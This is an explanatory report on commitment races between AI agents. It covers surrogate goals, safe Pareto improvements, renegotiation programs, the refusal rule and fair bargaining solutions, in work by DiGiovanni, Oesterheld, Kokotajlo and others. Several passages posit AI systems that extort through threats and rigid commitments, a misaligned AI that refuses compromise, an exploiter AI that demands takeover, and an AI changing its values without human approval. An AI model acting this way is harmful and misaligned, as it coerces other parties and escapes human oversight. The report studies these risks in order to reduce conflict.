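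Bob now hands his money to a program that also treats the deletion of a certain worthless file as being just as bad as the loss of the $10,000. It responds to threats against the file exactly as Bob would have responded to threats against the money. Suppose that deleting the file would cost Alice $490, slightly less than pressing the button, so she threatens the file instead. The program pays 80 percent of the time. The rest of the time, Alice deletes the file, which costs Bob nothing. On average, she gains $702 and he loses $800.

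If the program were less willing to pay to protect the file than the money, Alice might go back to threatening the money. DiGiovanni therefore focuses on the target's behaviour. The target has to be equally likely to give in to either threat, but what it wants doesn't have to change more broadly. Even if Alice doubts this, she may still threaten the file if that threat is cheaper to carry out. For example, if she thinks the program would pay only 75 percent of the time to save the file, she still prefers to threaten it as long as deleting it costs her less than $200.

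A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, and Bob still pays as often as before. But he can combine it with the refusal rule and pay just under a third of the time. If a threatener has already wired up the deletion of the file, Bob loses about $333 on average, compared with about $7,000 if she had wired up the button. This works only if Bob adopts the surrogate goal before she chooses what to threaten.

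### Renegotiation programs

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who do have expectations about each other and who choose whatever looks best to them. In its example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. Alice gets a payoff of 3 and Bob gets 1 if they meet in slot 1, and the reverse in slot 2. Slot 3 gives them 1 each, and if they don't agree on a slot, they both get nothing.

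Alice and Bob play this as a program game. Suppose Alice thinks Bob has probably submitted a program that asks for slot 2 but gives way to any program that always demands slot 1. Her best response is to submit a program that always demands slot 1. If Bob has the corresponding belief about her, he submits a program that always demands slot 2, and they never meet. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't prevent this, because Alice and Bob have to choose them beforehand.

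A renegotiation program adds a second stage to a player's original program. If the other player's program cannot renegotiate, the renegotiation program behaves exactly as the original would have. If both can renegotiate, each works out what the two original programs would have done to each other. If that result is wasteful, each proposes a replacement at least as good for both players. They carry out the replacement if the proposals match, and otherwise keep the original result. In this example, the original programs would have clashed, but both renegotiation programs propose slot 3, so each player gets 1 instead of nothing.

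Alice can keep her aggressive demand and still benefit from renegotiation. If she thinks Bob has a 60 percent chance of giving way to it, and a 50 percent chance of renegotiating to slot 3 if he doesn't, being able to renegotiate raises her expected payoff from 1.8 to 2. She loses nothing if his program can't renegotiate, unless it punishes hers for being able to. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players don't expect such punishment, and that they choose the more flexible program when the expected payoffs are equal. Under these assumptions, each player is always willing to use some renegotiation program.

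But the players may propose different replacements. Lotteries let them reach payoffs between the ones listed, so Alice might propose 2 for herself and 1 for Bob while Bob proposes the reverse. In the paper's improved version, each program announces a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

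The authors then argue that each player can safely add certain outcomes to the set. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The least Bob gets in any efficient outcome is 1, which he would also get by giving in completely. Alice can therefore offer him 1 without rewarding him for standing firm, so she adds all the outcomes in which he gets exactly 1 and she gets between 1 and 3. Bob adds the outcomes in which she gets exactly 1 and he gets between 1 and 3. The outcome that gives them 1 each is in both sets, so they can always agree on at least that.

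Alice's set has to depend on Bob's program. Against a timid program, she might have ended up with 1.5 while Bob got 0.5. If she accepted 1 each whatever Bob's program was, the rule might pick that outcome and leave her worse off.

### What renegotiation can guarantee

The paper's main theorem is that players who do what looks best to them can always use programs that guarantee each player at least their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. The theorem assumes that players don't expect to be punished for renegotiating or for adding the outcomes just described. It also assumes that the rule for choosing from the overlap leaves no one worse off when the players add outcomes that are better for both.

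The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the version of Chicken from the beginning of this report, a driver who swerves alone gets −1, the worst payoff in any efficient outcome, while a crash gives each driver −10. Renegotiation could therefore turn −10 into −1 for both. But suppose two players are dividing 10 and get nothing if their demands clash. An efficient division can give either player nothing, so the guarantee is zero for both, which is what they would have got anyway. The guarantee protects players from outcomes that are worse than surrender, such as wars and executed threats, but doesn't stop them from wasting the whole sum.

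Renegotiation doesn't guarantee anything better in general either, even if the programs repeat it and have to improve the outcome for both players every time. In the meeting game, Alice may think that Bob will let her have 2.9 by the last round as long as she lets him have 1.1. She then has no reason to offer him more. If Bob thinks the same about her, they end up with 1.1 each, although they could have shared a total of 4. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in any bargaining problem of the usual kind, beliefs like these can leave the players arbitrarily close to the guaranteed minimum.

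The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently, and can check how the other player's program would have responded to a different program. Without that last ability, Alice couldn't tell whether Bob had raised his demands because she was willing to renegotiate. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency may also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

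DiGiovanni now thinks the 2024 algorithm needs reworking. It offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in the right format, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's restraint seems to fix this, but he wants to confirm it formally. He also sees a reason opponents might punish renegotiation. Suppose Alice offers Bob the fallback only if he doesn't bargain harder against programs that renegotiate. He would lose the offer by bargaining harder, but he may have avoided learning the details of Alice's program for fear that she would exploit what he learned. If he knows only that she uses SPIs, he might demand more from anyone who does.

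### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs both require the other side to understand how a decision-maker works. Governments and people can rarely provide that understanding. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study SPIs that use only promises others can check afterwards from the players' actions. Courts or damage to reputation could enforce such promises.

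In one example, melting ice opens a sea route between two countries. Each can send its navy to claim the disputed part or just announce a claim. Either country could also claim the whole route, including the other's established waters, but if only one did so, it would provoke international outrage, so neither would normally try.

The countries agree to play a "token game" first. Each privately writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their answers at the same time. The answers have no effect by themselves, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery for each pair of answers. If one country writes "navy" and the other writes "announcement", the country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of controlling the whole route and the other has a one-third chance.

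| What they write | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One writes "navy" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries have the same incentives as before to choose either word. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, which doesn't fit this formula. An even chance of war and a peaceful settlement gives −4.) Some risk of war has to remain because the countries decide for themselves, not through delegates with altered goals, and they would write "navy" more often if two navies did no harm.

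The method works here because the countries have options that they wouldn't normally use. Ordinary Chicken has no such options. A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), also lets the players pay each other. This helps in many games, but not in the version of Chicken used earlier. Every outcome there except a crash already gives the highest possible total payoff, so those outcomes have to stay as they are. Changing only the payoff for a crash would change the drivers' incentives.

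The proposed solution brings in an outsider. The drivers play a token game, and if both play "straight", they swerve in reality and pay the outsider 10 each. Before playing, they sell the outsider the right to this payment. If he expects them to play the symmetric equilibrium, in which both play "straight" one time in a hundred, he should be willing to pay 0.2. Each driver receives 0.1, which raises their expected payoff from −0.1 to zero. The drivers still fear going straight as much as before, but if both choose it, they now lose money instead of their lives.

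This arrangement works only if the outsider can't influence the game, the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, and the price doesn't change what they expect of each other. The drivers must also be able to pay. Two AI systems that could destroy a civilisation may have nobody to sell such a contract to, and no way to compensate anyone for losses on that scale.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made SPIs based on token games much more common and more valuable than those from earlier methods, but it also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which SPI to use. Random games may not resemble the conflicts that matter most, however.

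### Softer conflict and higher demands

An SPI is safe relative to the strategies the players have already chosen. If they know that a clash will do less harm, they may choose more aggressive strategies, just as insurance can make people less careful.

The 8-or-wait game shows how serious this can be. Suppose an SPI gives each player 1 or 2, instead of nothing, when both commit to taking 8. The last two columns of the table use the equilibrium in which both players have the same strategy.

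| Payoff to each if both commit | Each expects, if they behave as before | Chance that each commits, once both adjust | Each then expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 75% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 100% | 2 |

Making the clash less harmful helps both players if they go on behaving as before. But if they adjust their behavior, they commit so much more often that both end up worse off than with no SPI. Once both have committed, each is still glad to have the SPI, because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing. Agents can therefore have good reason to adopt an SPI even when its availability has made all of them worse off.

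The table assumes players who understand the game perfectly. A terrible punishment is useful to them because they rarely incur it. But the agents in Kokotajlo's argument commit before they understand what they are doing. If an agent would commit 60 percent of the time whatever the consequences, making a clash less destructive only reduces the harm from its mistakes.

DiGiovanni recognises the danger, and expects agents to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. He considers two ways to make this precise. "Participation independence" means that Alice demands what she would if Bob had refused to take part. "Foreknowledge independence" means that she demands what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that he would refuse. If she demands 60 percent of a resource whatever Bob does, but would have demanded only 50 percent had she known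 he wouldn't take part, she meets the first condition but not the second.

In the simultaneous setting of the 2024 paper, the first condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to prefer the SPI. But the first condition isn't enough to prevent the losses in the table, where both players demand more because they expect conflict to do less harm. The second condition would rule this out, but it is harder to meet or verify because it depends on what an agent would have done if it had known something else. DiGiovanni says it is unclear exactly why agents would need to insist on it, though some researchers think it is important.

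### Oesterheld's justification gap

Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the argument. If an SPI makes everyone better off than their default strategies would, the players have a reason to prefer it to the default, but they could also do something else. For example, Aliceland could publicly commit to seizing the desert whatever Bobbesia does. If it expects Bobbesia to back down, this commitment looks better than either the default or the SPI, which here is the agreement to disarm.

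The equilibrium result for SPIs shows that neither country gains by deviating once both have adopted the matching programs. It doesn't explain why they would choose that equilibrium, since a program game can have many others, including ones that favour Aliceland.

The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues are one possible answer, because they don't rely on a particular default. Alice can add a renegotiation stage to whatever program she was going to use, even an aggressive one. This closes the gap if the assumptions about punishment hold. Oesterheld has also discussed splitting the decision in two, so that an agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments. The agent would have to avoid relying on that plan before adopting the goal. He worries about someone who expects an AI system with surrogate goals to manage their resources in 20 years, and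 who therefore makes many decisions differently in the meantime.

### Could agents race to adopt an SPI?

An agent can adopt a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) early without taking anything from the other side. If Alice adds a renegotiation stage and keeps her demands the same, Bob loses nothing by learning this before he adds his own. This removes the main cause of a commitment race, which is that each agent gains by committing before the other.

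But agents may disagree about which SPI to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In the meeting game, Alice could bind herself to accept only slot 1 as a replacement, hoping Bob will then agree. If Bob has bound himself to slot 2 in the same way, they again get nothing. The sets in the 2024 paper prevent this by including the outcome that gives each player 1. Alice and Bob can still compete for the remaining 2 units, so they have a reason to hurry, but they can no longer fall below the guaranteed minimum.

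Agents may also need to adopt an SPI before they commit to anything else. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demanding 60 percent of a resource, before either can verify what the other has done. Such a commitment could forbid the later changes that an SPI requires. Surrogate goals arguably work only if they come first, because an agent that already has a surrogate goal sets its demands while it still has something to lose from threats. If the demands come first, whoever sets them knows that the threats will target something worthless. DiGiovanni also suspects that agents may have less reason to use SPIs when one of them moves first. The 2024 results assume simultaneous choices. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the core argument holds without this assumption, but he wants to check it more carefully.

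Human developers could rule out an SPI by accident. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, they sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach a human, but somebody would have to make sure that the system couldn't use it as an excuse for other changes.

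DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs even if nobody encourages them to. He still wants to make this more likely, because the stakes are high and an early mistake could be permanent. CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule SPIs out. So the case for SPIs depends on some agents being careful early enough. This demands less of them than solving bargaining in general, but Kokotajlo feared that agents would be hasty early on.

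### Conditions, delays and postponed thought

A simpler remedy is to attach an escape clause to every commitment. Alice could demand 8 out of 10 unless she finds that Bob has made an incompatible commitment, in which case she takes 2. If Bob knows about the clause, he commits to demanding 8 without a clause of his own, and gets the 8. DiGiovanni gives this as a reason agents might prefer unconditional commitments even when they could make conditional ones.

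Suppose that under Alice's clause, they instead take 5 each if Bob has a matching clause. This works when both have it, but she still has to decide what to do if Bob has committed unconditionally. If she gives in, he has a reason to leave out the clause, and if she holds firm, they both get nothing. She could use the refusal rule to decide, but only if she already has an idea of what is fair.

The Boomerang protocol relies on a mandatory delay, which can prevent some clashes. In the example of haggling by letter, if the offers became binding only after the letters had had time to arrive, Alice and Bob would discover the conflict while they could still change their minds.

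They would still have to decide who should back down. Both would also have to be unable to commit without the delay, since an agent that could secretly bind itself at once would gain the advantage of committing first. A court could refuse to enforce hasty contracts, but no court supervises an AI system that rewrites its own code. A delay in clock time also doesn't change who comes first in logical time, so a commitment that Alice can predict may influence her before the delay begins.

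The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) claimed that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have little trouble with commitment races. Its author later withdrew most of the claim.

An agent can also gain time by not thinking about possible enemies until it has a good general policy, as Kokotajlo suggested. This protects it from giving in to commitments it would otherwise have foreseen, but doesn't stop others from making them. If Bob knows that Alice won't think about him until Friday, he can commit on Thursday, and will if he expects her to give in once she thinks about him. Waiting helps Alice only if by Friday she has a policy for dealing with opponents who have already committed, and Bob expects her to have one.

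Waiting is also risky if some useful commitments have to be made early. An agent that puts off all thought about threats may not adopt a surrogate goal until someone has already threatened what it really cares about. DiGiovanni similarly worries that training AI systems to avoid hasty commitments might also make them too slow to adopt the commitments that support SPIs.

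## Does refusal work against an opponent who has already committed?

Refusal discourages a threat only if the person who would make it expects refusal. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10, and Bob follows the refusal rule, accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough that Alice would do better by asking for 5. If Alice knows this before she chooses her demand, she does best to ask for 5. But if she has already bound herself to demand 9 because she expected him to give in, his policy comes too late to change her demand. She gets just under 5 on average, and he gets about 0.56.

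DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), distinguishes choices that are good ex ante, judged by what the agent knew when it chose, from those that are good ex post, judged by how things turned out. DiGiovanni thinks an agent that is uncertain about its opponent can reasonably take a gamble that sometimes ends in war. People often infer that very intelligent agents will avoid war because some available deal would leave both sides better off, but this overlooks the agents' uncertainty. If Alice thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Bob always gives in and a 30 percent chance that he never does, demanding 9 has an expected value of 6.3 to her, while a fair demand is worth 5. If the gamble fails, both get nothing, but her reasoning wasn't mistaken.

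Some of the uncertainty comes from private information. Two countries might prefer a lottery weighted by their strength to a war, but each may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength. The rest comes from the race itself, because agents commit before they know each other's demands. DiGiovanni notes that if fighting is destructive enough, each side can say that both would be better off letting it take the whole prize than fighting.

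### What Samin's answer covers

Samin holds that Bob can ignore the timing of Alice's commitment and respond to her demand as he would to any other. Samin and DiGiovanni argued about this in 2026, in comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). One advantage DiGiovanni had listed for SPIs was that agents don't have to agree on what is fair. Samin replied that smart agents using logical decision theories should solve that problem straightforwardly, and he linked to his guide to the refusal rule.

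DiGiovanni read the guide as claiming that an opponent who best-responds to the rule will split the sum fairly, and that one who doesn't will at least not make everyone lose all of it. He objected to a further claim, that early commitments don't matter because it would be irrational to threaten someone who has this policy. He agreed that the threat would be irrational for an opponent who knows about the policy, but wrote that "the whole problem" is that she might have expected a different one.

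Samin and DiGiovanni are partly talking about different decisions. Samin gives Bob a good reason not to reward Alice for committing early, which is that rewarding her would lead other people to commit early too. But this is advice for Bob, and following it can't undo a commitment Alice made before she knew how he would respond. Samin also expects threats to be rare, because agents will see that threatening someone like Bob doesn't pay. DiGiovanni doubts that they will always see this in time.

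### Why an opponent might avoid finding out

Alice could look at Bob's policy before she commits, and demand 9 only if he would give in. But as in the 8-or-wait game, an opponent who expects her to look first and then do the best she can has good reason to commit.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, DiGiovanni argued that this is the core of the commitment races problem. Depending on their early beliefs, would-be exploiters may have strong reasons not to best-respond, and they may refuse to revise those beliefs for fear of losing bargaining power. Much like a refuser, they can reason that an agent who compromises with others' demands to avoid conflict will lose out, and so adopt something like a moral rule against being fair.

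DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for asking for a fair share and rejecting unfair demands more often the greedier they are. People who recommend this policy don't choose it based on their opponent's policy, because they don't want to be exploitable. He asks why they are so confident that the opponent will choose her policy based on theirs.

One commenter on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* suggested two reasons why she might. She may have read her opponent's source code and seen that it rejects high demands, or she may believe that most agents accept only roughly fair offers. DiGiovanni agreed that both are important possibilities. But an agent that has committed to a high demand can hope that others will read its code and demand less. And if some agents may already have committed to high demands, insisting on fair offers from everyone is risky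 too.

Updateless agents face this difficulty too. DiGiovanni grants that open-minded updatelessness can save an agent from careless commitments, such as insisting on one impartial way to divide the gains because it had never thought of another. But if two updateless agents both decline to act on what they know about each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, where each is more inclined to go straight the more it expects the other to swerve.

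### Would capable agents all adopt the same policy?

The Fair Policy would work if practically everyone used it. DiGiovanni argues that when agents have to commit before they can communicate, such wide use would require them to decide in nearly the same way and to expect that of each other. He finds this implausible, partly because an AI system could become powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining before it was especially good at bargaining. Two systems that accept the same decision theory might also model a problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts where ideal reasoning would take too long.

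He also doesn't expect agents to converge by discovering which way of bargaining works best, because that depends on whom they bargain with. An AI system that has mostly dealt with agents that give in will learn different lessons from one that has mostly dealt with agents that refuse. Better reasoners should come to agree on methods for many problems, such as predicting the weather, but in bargaining the problem is created by other agents, who are adapting too.

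Competition won't necessarily favour agents that follow the refusal rule. DiGiovanni argues that competition favours a disposition if others can see it and treat the agent better as a result. If Alice commits before she can learn anything about Bob, his willingness to refuse brings him no such benefit. An agent that has benefited from visible commitments therefore has no obvious reason to demand only its fair share when nobody can see its policy in time, unless its opponent's choice is closely tied to its own.

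### When only some agents refuse

Refusal deters less when some agents give in. Suppose Alice has to fix one demand for everyone she will meet and can't tell them apart. A share *r* of them follow the refusal rule, so they accept a demand for 9 with a probability just below 5/9, and the rest always yield. From a demand for 9 she expects about

9(1 − *r*) + 9 × (5/9)*r* = 9 − 4*r*.

Alice would get 5 from everyone by demanding 5. If she demands 9 instead, refusers accept with probability just under 5/9, which still gives her almost 5 on average. Bob's rule therefore leaves her with almost nothing to lose if she wrongly guesses that he will yield, and demanding 9 is better overall unless almost nobody yields.

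To deter her, refusers have to accept less often. If they accept with probability *q*, she does worse by demanding 9 only when *q* is below 1 − 4/(9*r*).

| Share who refuse | Alice expects from demanding 9, under the ordinary rule | To deter her, refusers must accept less often than | A refuser who meets the demand then expects less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 56% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 51% | 0.51 |
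| 70% | 6.2 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 11% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 7.8 | impossible | – |

If half the population refuses, the refusers can accept at most about 11 percent of the time and still deter her. When *r* is below 4/9, even total refusal doesn't deter her, because the agents who yield are enough to give her more than 5 on average. Greedier demands are harder to deter, and for a demand of almost the whole 10, at least half the population would have to refuse every time.

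A refuser loses little by refusing more harshly when the demand is for 9, because accepting would give him only 1. At *r* = 0.5, his average falls from 0.56 to 0.11, although the two players together now lose about 8.9 of the 10 instead of 4.4. He has more to lose against a demand for 6, because giving in would get him 4. He has to accept less than two thirds of the time instead of five sixths, which lowers his average from about 3.33 to 2.67.

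Each refuser suffers this loss alone, while everyone Alice might have met benefits, including those who always yield. If she can't identify him, his refusal hardly changes what she expects from the population. Samin would still have him refuse, on the principle that an agent should not give in to someone who committed because she expected agents in general to give in. That may be a good policy if many agents adopt it, but a single agent who adopts it among others who mostly yield will suffer the loss without deterring anyone.

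Here too, Alice's decision depends on her estimate of *r* when she commits. If she thinks that 20 percent of agents refuse, she expects 8.2 and goes ahead, even if the true figure is 95 percent. The risk of meeting other bullies may not stop her either. If she meets another agent who has committed to 9, she gets nothing, whereas she could have had 1 by staying free to give in. She gains 4 from each agent who yields, so she breaks even if she meets one who yields for every four bullies, as long as she loses only the deal in a clash.

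This assumes that Alice makes the same demand of everyone. If she could recognise refusers, she would demand 5 from them and 9 from the rest, and the ordinary rule would protect anyone who used it. The calculation therefore supports DiGiovanni's objection only for commitments that agents make before they can tell whom they are dealing with.

### Punishing an idea of fairness

Soto thinks the refusal rule is compelling only if you picture an opponent who will best-respond to it. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he described an opponent who tries to make *you* best-respond instead. She checks what you consider fair and punishes you more the further it is from her own view.

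Suppose Alice considers 8 for herself and 2 for Bob fair. If Bob agrees, he gets 2. If he insists on an even split, she accepts with a probability just below 2/5, so he expects just under 2. If Bob chose his idea of fairness to suit her policy, he would therefore adopt hers. But Alice is following the refusal rule with a different fair split, so any reason Bob has to hold out applies equally to her. If neither adapts and Bob proposes the even split, both get nothing just over 60 percent of the time and average just under 2 each.

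The rule works the same way whatever split an agent considers fair. Most people would say Alice's idea of fairness is unreasonable when the two have equal claims, but that judgement isn't part of the rule. A commenter on Samin's guide made a similar point about threats. Threateners and their targets both have to decide whether their strategy should depend on the other's, and targets have the same incentive to ignore threats as threateners have to ignore refusal.

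According to Soto, trying to shape your opponent's incentives makes sense if you think her policy is one level less sophisticated than yours, because she will then respond to what you do. Responding to her makes sense if you think her policy is one level more sophisticated. Which of these an agent believes may depend on its earliest beliefs, and it may keep those beliefs because revising them would weaken its position. Soto calls such beliefs "trapped priors".

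### Would smart agents compete in sophistication?

Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher one gets $9. He expected that once both sides had reached some minimum level, neither would gain from being more sophisticated than the other. Against an opponent stupid enough to compete in levels, he would refuse every offer under $9, whatever level that opponent picked.

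This answers the worry that agents would have to keep climbing forever, because an agent gains nothing by climbing against a policy that ignores its level. But refusing everything under $9 succeeds only if the opponent then gives in. If the opponent is just as stubborn, both get nothing. Yudkowsky has shown that an agent can opt out of the competition, but not that its opponents will opt out in response.

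Soto replied that levels were only an illustration. He accepted that a superintelligence could adopt Yudkowsky's policy, and that most of them might conceivably do something close enough to it to avoid waste, but he asked why this was likely. In his view, wanting a policy that doesn't reward sophistication is already an idea of fairness, though a more abstract one than an even split, and other agents may not share it. A young superintelligence that thinks most others are simulating it and best-responding will want to be stubborn. He added that the policy also "sucks" for the player who loses the $1, and perhaps for one who could have made a very aggressive commitment and got a few others to give in.

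Soto finds a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, but he doesn't show that conflict is likely, because he gives no evidence that many agents would start with such beliefs. He may also make the preference sound more arbitrary than it is. Only Alice has a selfish reason to want the split to be 8 and 2, but any agent that doesn't know whether its opponents are cleverer has a selfish reason to want cleverness not to matter. An agent confident that it is cleverer or more stubborn than its opponents lacks that reason, and such agents are the most likely to cause trouble.

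### Compromise by stages

Yudkowsky's older idea of accepting bargains that are worse for both sides might seem to help here, since two stubborn agents could settle somewhere between their positions. In the version that DiGiovanni discusses, each agent prepares a list of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Yudkowsky's example starts with 100 for each, then 98 for the agent and 99 for its opponent, then 96 and 98. Each step gives the agent less and also leaves its opponent a little worse off, so nobody gains from an inflated idea of fairness. Unless one side's idea of fairness is very skewed, the lists should overlap.

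DiGiovanni agrees that this avoids conflict without bad incentives if both sides take part, but he argues that one side might not. In his example, Friendly is an AI system with good values and Clippy is one without them. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down, and it doesn't mind conflict much anyway. Clippy refuses the procedure because, if it agreed, Friendly would know that the worst kind of conflict could no longer happen and might demand more.

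Friendly could promise not to demand more from opponents who take part, but this promise would be hard to verify, just like the similar condition on SPIs. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so sure of winning, but says this needs its own argument. If Clippy is wrong about Friendly, both may suffer, however good the procedure would have been.

### Advantages of being fair

Fair and greedy agents may not be completely symmetric. Kokotajlo pointed out that bullying works less well the more agents have defences against it. Where many do, he argues, a bully at best wastes resources and will probably get into destructive fights. The others might even unite against it before it has done anything.

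Such an alliance could be a much stronger deterrent than individual refusals. In the population where half the agents follow the ordinary refusal rule, Alice expects 7 from demanding 9, which is 2 more than from a fair demand. If third parties punished her for making the commitment at all, a penalty slightly above 2 would make it unprofitable. If she were penalized only when someone refused her demand, the penalty would have to exceed 9, on top of the lost deal. If 90 percent of the agents follow the rule, these thresholds fall to 0.4 and 1. But the allies would have to notice her commitment and agree that it was bullying, and disagreement about what counts as bullying caused the war in Kokotajlo's original example.

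DiGiovanni thinks more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than greedy ones, because fair demands are in some sense symmetric and evolution tends to produce creatures that care about symmetric fairness for its own sake. He therefore doesn't expect greedy demands to be the norm. He thinks an agent would probably need values that are extreme by human standards, and little to lose, to gamble on a greedy demand.

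Whether an agent makes a large demand can depend heavily on how much it would lose if refused. Suppose Alice thinks 60 percent of agents yield and the rest never do. Demanding 9 is worth 5.4 to her if refusal means losing only the deal. If refusal also leads to a fight in which she loses more than 1, she does better asking for 5. Most agents with something to protect would hold back at these odds, but DiGiovanni points out that nobody knows what misaligned AI systems might prefer.

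A large enough prize, however, might lead an agent to accept a high risk that its threat will fail. Kokotajlo compared a world with a few very capable AI systems to human societies in which a clever elite exploits everyone else, and said that this typically isn't so bad. Dai thought it could be much worse, because today's exploiters have to keep people alive to work for them, avoid driving them to rebellion, and pay for surveillance. A future exploiter could avoid all this by demanding that its victims build an AI system that shares the exploiter's goals and let it take over. Kokotajlo agreed that there are many such differences and said he was keen to study them.

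Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both think these asymmetries exist, but they differ mainly on how much the asymmetries help. Kokotajlo is optimistic overall. He expects that AI systems would build a society at least as good at cooperating as dath ilan, the society in Yudkowsky's fiction, though he is far from confident that the asymmetries are strong enough to solve the problem. DiGiovanni doubts that they favour fair agents very strongly. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to arguments that make this look nearly certain.

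They also agreed on Kokotajlo's distinction between exploiting an agent, which benefits the exploiter, and merely hurting it. DiGiovanni replied that this makes protection from exploitation almost trivial, and that the hard part is doing well against opponents who don't respond to it. If Bob follows the refusal rule and Alice demands 9, she gets no more than her fair share, so she hasn't exploited him, but he ends up with 0.56 instead of 5. If she committed because it looked profitable beforehand, she need not be the sort of idiot Yudkowsky had in mind.

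### What would settle the question

Refusal works in some populations and fails in others, so the answer depends on what agents will believe about each other when they first become able to bind themselves, and on what they will be able to see. If AI systems could publish verifiable bargaining policies before anyone had made a binding demand, Alice would know who would refuse her. DiGiovanni's objection would then be much weaker, unless some agents could still commit in secret or had reasons not to look at the published policies.

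Soto has said that he would think superintelligences much more likely to coordinate eventually if he became convinced that trapped priors aren't a problem. Intelligent agents would have to come to agree before they commit, so showing that they agree in the end wouldn't be enough. DiGiovanni's case, on the other hand, would be stronger if capable AI systems kept making large, binding demands when they couldn't see their opponents' policies, even after considering that those opponents might do the same.

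One commenter asked why people can't leave such problems to the AI systems. DiGiovanni answered that early systems may be no better at commitment races than human specialists, because these races are subtle and unlike most of the problems on which a system would have proved its abilities. He added that developers might make bad decisions on the systems' behalf, such as training them to follow the Fair Policy "with no other robustness measures". He would leave the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to later, more capable systems, but would have people first make sure that safeguards such as SPIs are in place.

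## Can the refusal rule be extended to other games?

To use the refusal rule, an agent needs to know what outcome would be fair, so that it can tell how greedy a demand is. It also needs to know the baseline, or what would have happened without the demand, so that it can tell whether someone is threatening it. Both are clear in the Ultimatum Game, where two people with equal claims divide $10. The fair split is $5 each, and without a deal they both get nothing.

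The refusal rule is harder to apply in most other games, partly because payoffs have no common unit. Bob's payoffs show only how much he wants one outcome compared with another. If you doubled them all, he would make the same choices, but an "equal" split between him and Alice would change. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his 2013 essay on fairness, where he asked readers to assume "a magical solution N" that gives the fair division.

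### Two candidates for the fair outcome

Economists have proposed several versions of N. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, meaning what each player gets if bargaining fails. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival in 1975. Their solution is the efficient outcome in which both players get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, meaning the most each could gain in a deal that leaves the other no worse off than if bargaining fails.

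When two people split $10 and care only about money, both solutions give each person $5. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are planning a joint project. One plan gives Alice 0 and Bob 10, and another gives Alice 10 and Bob 7. They can mix the two plans in any proportion or throw value away, and if they can't agree they both get 0. If an efficient deal gives Alice *x*, it gives Bob 10 − 0.3*x*.

The product *x*(10 − 0.3*x*) rises until *x* reaches 10, so Nash's solution gives Alice 10 and Bob 7. Each player could get at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts. Solving *x* = 10 − 0.3*x* gives about 7.69 each.

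Alice can defend Nash's solution by pointing out that it gives her 2.31 more than the alternative and gives Bob only 0.69 less. Bob can reasonably reply that Nash's solution can leave him worse off when the only change is that new options are added. Suppose that before they discovered the plan worth 10 to Alice and 7 to Bob, their best compromise was 7.5 each, and both solutions selected it. After the discovery, Nash's solution gives Bob only 7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution never lowers a player's payoff when options are added, as long as the most each player could hope for stays the same.

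But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can depend on plans nobody would choose. If a regulator banned every plan that gives Bob more than 8, Alice and Bob could still get 7.69 each, but the solution would shift to 9.09 for Alice and 7.27 for Bob because Bob's maximum would be lower. Nash's solution would not change. Mathematicians can prove which properties each solution has, but they can't prove which properties a fair solution must have.

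If Alice thinks Nash's solution is fair, she claims 10, and if Bob prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, he claims 7.69. No plan gives them both what they claim. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* uses these two solutions in its example of a war, where one AI system counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the joint project, Bob asks for 0.69 more than Alice thinks he should get, and she asks for 2.31 more than he thinks she should get. If both have bound themselves to punish bullies heavily, these differences are enough to start a fight.

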